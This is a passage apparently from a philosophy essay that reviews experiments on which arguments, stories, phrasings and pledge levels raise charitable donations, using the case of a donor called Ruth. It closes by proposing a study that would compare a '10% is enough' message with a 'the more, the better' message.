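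The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel at first found that philosophical arguments did not increase giving. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four online experiments that compared arguments for giving, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both together, and a control text, such as a passage from a school physics book. Schwitzgebel recalls in the magazine Nautilus that moving stories raised donations above the control level, but arguments that giving is good or is a duty never did.

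He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then invited other people to write better arguments, and received 90. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two experiments with these texts. In the first, 2,161 people read one of five promising arguments or a control text, and then chose how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice could bring a large benefit.

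Schwitzgebel published a simpler breakdown of the second experiment in The Splintered Mind's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024). Several of its comparisons bear on how to talk to Ruth:

| The argument ... | Average gift with this feature | Average gift without it | Arguments with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that giving something is better than nothing | $3.56 | $3.40 | 6 |
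| says that giving is common | $3.46 | $3.41 | 7 |
| stresses how little a rich donor loses by giving | $3.69 | $3.29 | 27 |
| appeals to the reader's self-interest | $3.22 | $3.49 | 22 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, so reminding people that small gifts count, as a supporter of moral degrees might, had no clear effect. Neither did telling them that others give, although Alexander's case for 10% depends on people expecting others to give that much too. The last row suggests that presenting giving as an opportunity by dwelling on how good it feels may backfire.

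These are weak tests because the researchers did not vary one feature at a time, so an argument that said giving was common might also have been badly written. The rankings also depend on the method of analysis. Appeals to equality came first in the simple breakdown but were among the less useful features in the fuller analysis.

The most successful argument of the 90 raised an average of $4.88. It repeats Singer's pond example, but the question is only whether we should use "at least some of our extra money" to help children in severe poverty. It includes no required amount and no claim that giving less than the most one can is wrong. It also includes the claim that $5 can save a life by providing a mosquito net. At $5,500 per death prevented, a $5 gift prevents about a thousandth of a death. The argument therefore exaggerated its main fact roughly a thousandfold, so its success in raising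 money shouldn't be taken as a sign that it is true.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, compared how a version of Singer's argument and a photograph and story of a child in need affected donations. Singer was one of the researchers. They recruited 1,260 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed their checks. Each participant could donate part of a $100 prize they might win.

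| Appeal | Average gift |
|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Child's photograph and story | $45.51 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |

The argument and the photograph each raised donations, and the differences among the four appeals were not statistically significant. The evidence for the argument alone is modest, since its effect was significant only in a one-sided test, which relies on the researchers having predicted the direction of the effect. People who read the argument were no more likely than the control group to agree that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty, so a stronger belief in a duty does not seem to be why they gave more.

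Although participants could choose any amount, their gifts clustered at $0, $50 and $100. If people generally settle on amounts that stand out, removing an official threshold for giving may lead them to set their own.

Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, also found that an argument like Singer's raised more than a control text, and that a recipient's own story raised the most. They then tested two sets of figures about a cash transfer programme, one showing it to be highly effective and the other barely useful. Both raised about the same amount, so readers did not seem to take in what the numbers meant. This is a problem for a public message built on degrees, because Ruth may not respond to the difference between preventing one death and preventing five unless someone makes it vivid.

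In two preregistered experiments with 3,700 people in total, *Demanding the morally demanding* (Grodeck and Schoenegger, 2023) varied how strongly participants were told to give, which none of the experiments above did. Participants read either a text on British parliamentary procedure or a moral argument about global poverty, and could then give any part of £1 they had earned to the charity GiveDirectly. In the first experiment, some versions of the argument ended with an extra sentence saying that "you can do a lot of good" by giving, that "you should" give, or that "you are morally obligated to" give.

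The argument itself raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and raised the total donated by 52% and 43%. But none of the extra sentences made a clear difference. In the second experiment, the researchers put the argument on a page of Giving What We Can's website, and "morally obligated" again made no clear difference. In both experiments, they could rule out a large effect of the wording on how many people gave.

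Many philosophers have worried that strong demands put people off, and Giving What We Can found that talking about opportunity persuaded more people to join. Grodeck and Schoenegger's result doesn't refute either view. One sentence after two paragraphs of argument may be too little to change how people hear a request, and people resent losing £1 less than losing a tenth of their income. "Morally obligated to give" also doesn't specify an amount, so the experiments tested the language of duty but not a required level of giving.

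### Even a penny

In 1976 the psychologists Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder found that more householders gave when door-to-door charity collectors added that "even a penny will help". The phrase makes even the smallest gift acceptable, and is about as close as fundraisers come to telling people that there is no threshold to meet.

Later studies mostly confirm that adding a phrase such as "even a penny will help" to a request brings in more donors. *The Legitimization of Paltry Favors Effect* (Andrews, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) combined 19 studies with 2,730 participants. Without postal requests and studies that counted pledges instead of gifts, the results were consistent, and the phrase multiplied the odds of giving by about 2.4. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise give, about 51 would give after hearing it.

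A larger review, *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (2017), found that the phrase increased the number of people who gave across 34 comparisons, but made the average gift smaller across 11 comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving totals about 7% higher with the phrase, a difference well within what chance would produce.

So telling people that any amount is welcome may have more effect on who gives than on how much a charity receives. That could still matter to Ruth's friends if people who start small give more later, but studies of single requests cannot show whether they do. "Even a penny will help" reassures people who give little, but it leaves out the other half of the scalar message, that giving much more would be much better.

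### Keeping a promise

At the end of their experiments, Grodeck and Schoenegger described Giving What We Can and randomly varied whether its pledge was for 1% or 10% of income. People told about the 1% pledge rated their likelihood of taking it at 2.47 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the 10% pledge. In the 1% group, 34 of 601 people clicked a link to learn more, compared with 21 of 593 in the 10% group, but this difference could be due to chance.

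The lower target would need to attract far more people to raise as much money as the higher one. Suppose that everyone in the experiment had Ruth's salary, and that everyone who clicked took the pledge and kept it. For every 1,000 people, the 1% pledge would raise about $34,000 a year and the 10% pledge about $212,000. The 10% pledge would still raise more if only a fifth of those who took it kept it, even if everyone kept the 1% pledge. Clicking a link is very different from pledging, but the calculation suggests that a high target can be worth setting even if it puts off many people.

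Many Giving What We Can members stop giving, or at least stop reporting their gifts. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that about 59% of people who take the 10% pledge record a gift in their first year. Some of the others may give without recording it, but surveys of members found no meaningful sign that most do. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, members drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated, but those who stay give more over time.

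Giving What We Can expects the average new member to give about $100,000 over a lifetime, but after adjustments it credits its work with only about $15,000 of effective giving per member. Members are not a random sample. Many would have given without a pledge, so what they give is a poor guide to how a 10% standard would affect other people's giving.

People who take the temporary trial pledge before the 10% pledge are much more likely to keep the 10% pledge than the average member. The smaller first step may prepare them for a larger promise, as Alexander's idea of asking each person for what she can manage would suggest, or the trial may screen out people who would have given up anyway.

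Members who promise to give a fixed amount can break that promise, but people who only hear an argument for giving may stop sooner. A commenter on The Splintered Mind said several of his students began giving after reading Singer's essay, but those he followed up with had stopped after the semester ended. He suspected they had realised that the argument asks for more than most people can sustain. This is an anecdote with no comparison group.

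Schwitzgebel replied with figures on how much professors said they gave in 2008. Among those who gave anything, ethicists reported giving an average of 3.7% of their income, about the same as professors outside philosophy (3.6%) and more than other philosophers (2.6%).

The pledge figures also don't show how many people leave because of guilt or exhaustion. A member who stops reporting might be burnt out, newly unemployed, no longer interested, or still giving as before. The story of the "death counter" doesn't show how common such guilt is, or whether a 10% line would protect people from it. To find out, researchers would have to ask members regularly about guilt and exhaustion from the day they joined, and keep contacting those who left, because a survey of only current members would miss the people the demands had hurt most.

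### A direct comparison

None of these experiments compares "10% is enough" with "the more, the better". A researcher could do so by giving people with regular incomes the same argument for giving, followed by one of three endings:

| Ending | Is it acceptable on Norcross's theory? |
|---|---|
| "You ought to give 10%. If you do, you have done enough." | Only by the standard of some conversations |
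| "We ask everyone to give 10%." | Yes, because it is a request and not a claim about duty |
| "Every extra dollar does more good, and no amount is the right one." | Yes |

The second ending is needed to separate the effect of a target from the effect of believing in a moral threshold. If the first two endings raised about the same amount, the target would explain the result, and people could benefit from it without believing in a threshold. If the first raised much more, the belief itself would be increasing donations.

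A fourth group would read the argument with no extra ending. The researcher would follow everyone for several years, check gifts against receipts, and ask about guilt, exhaustion and whether people had stopped giving. If gifts varied as much as they did in Lindauer and colleagues' experiment, each group would need about 1,000 people to detect a 10% difference in the average gift. Real yearly giving varies far more, so the groups would need to be larger.

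Average donations would not be enough to compare the effects of two messages. A 10% standard might persuade people who give nothing to start, while making people who give 20% feel free to cut back. Total giving could then be the same under both messages even though they had affected every donor differently.

If the first ending did best on every measure, a scalar consequentialist or a maximizer would have a strong reason to want people to believe that 10% is enough, but no new reason to believe it themselves. Only someone who judges moral standards by their usefulness, as Alexander does, could treat the result as evidence that Ruth had done enough.
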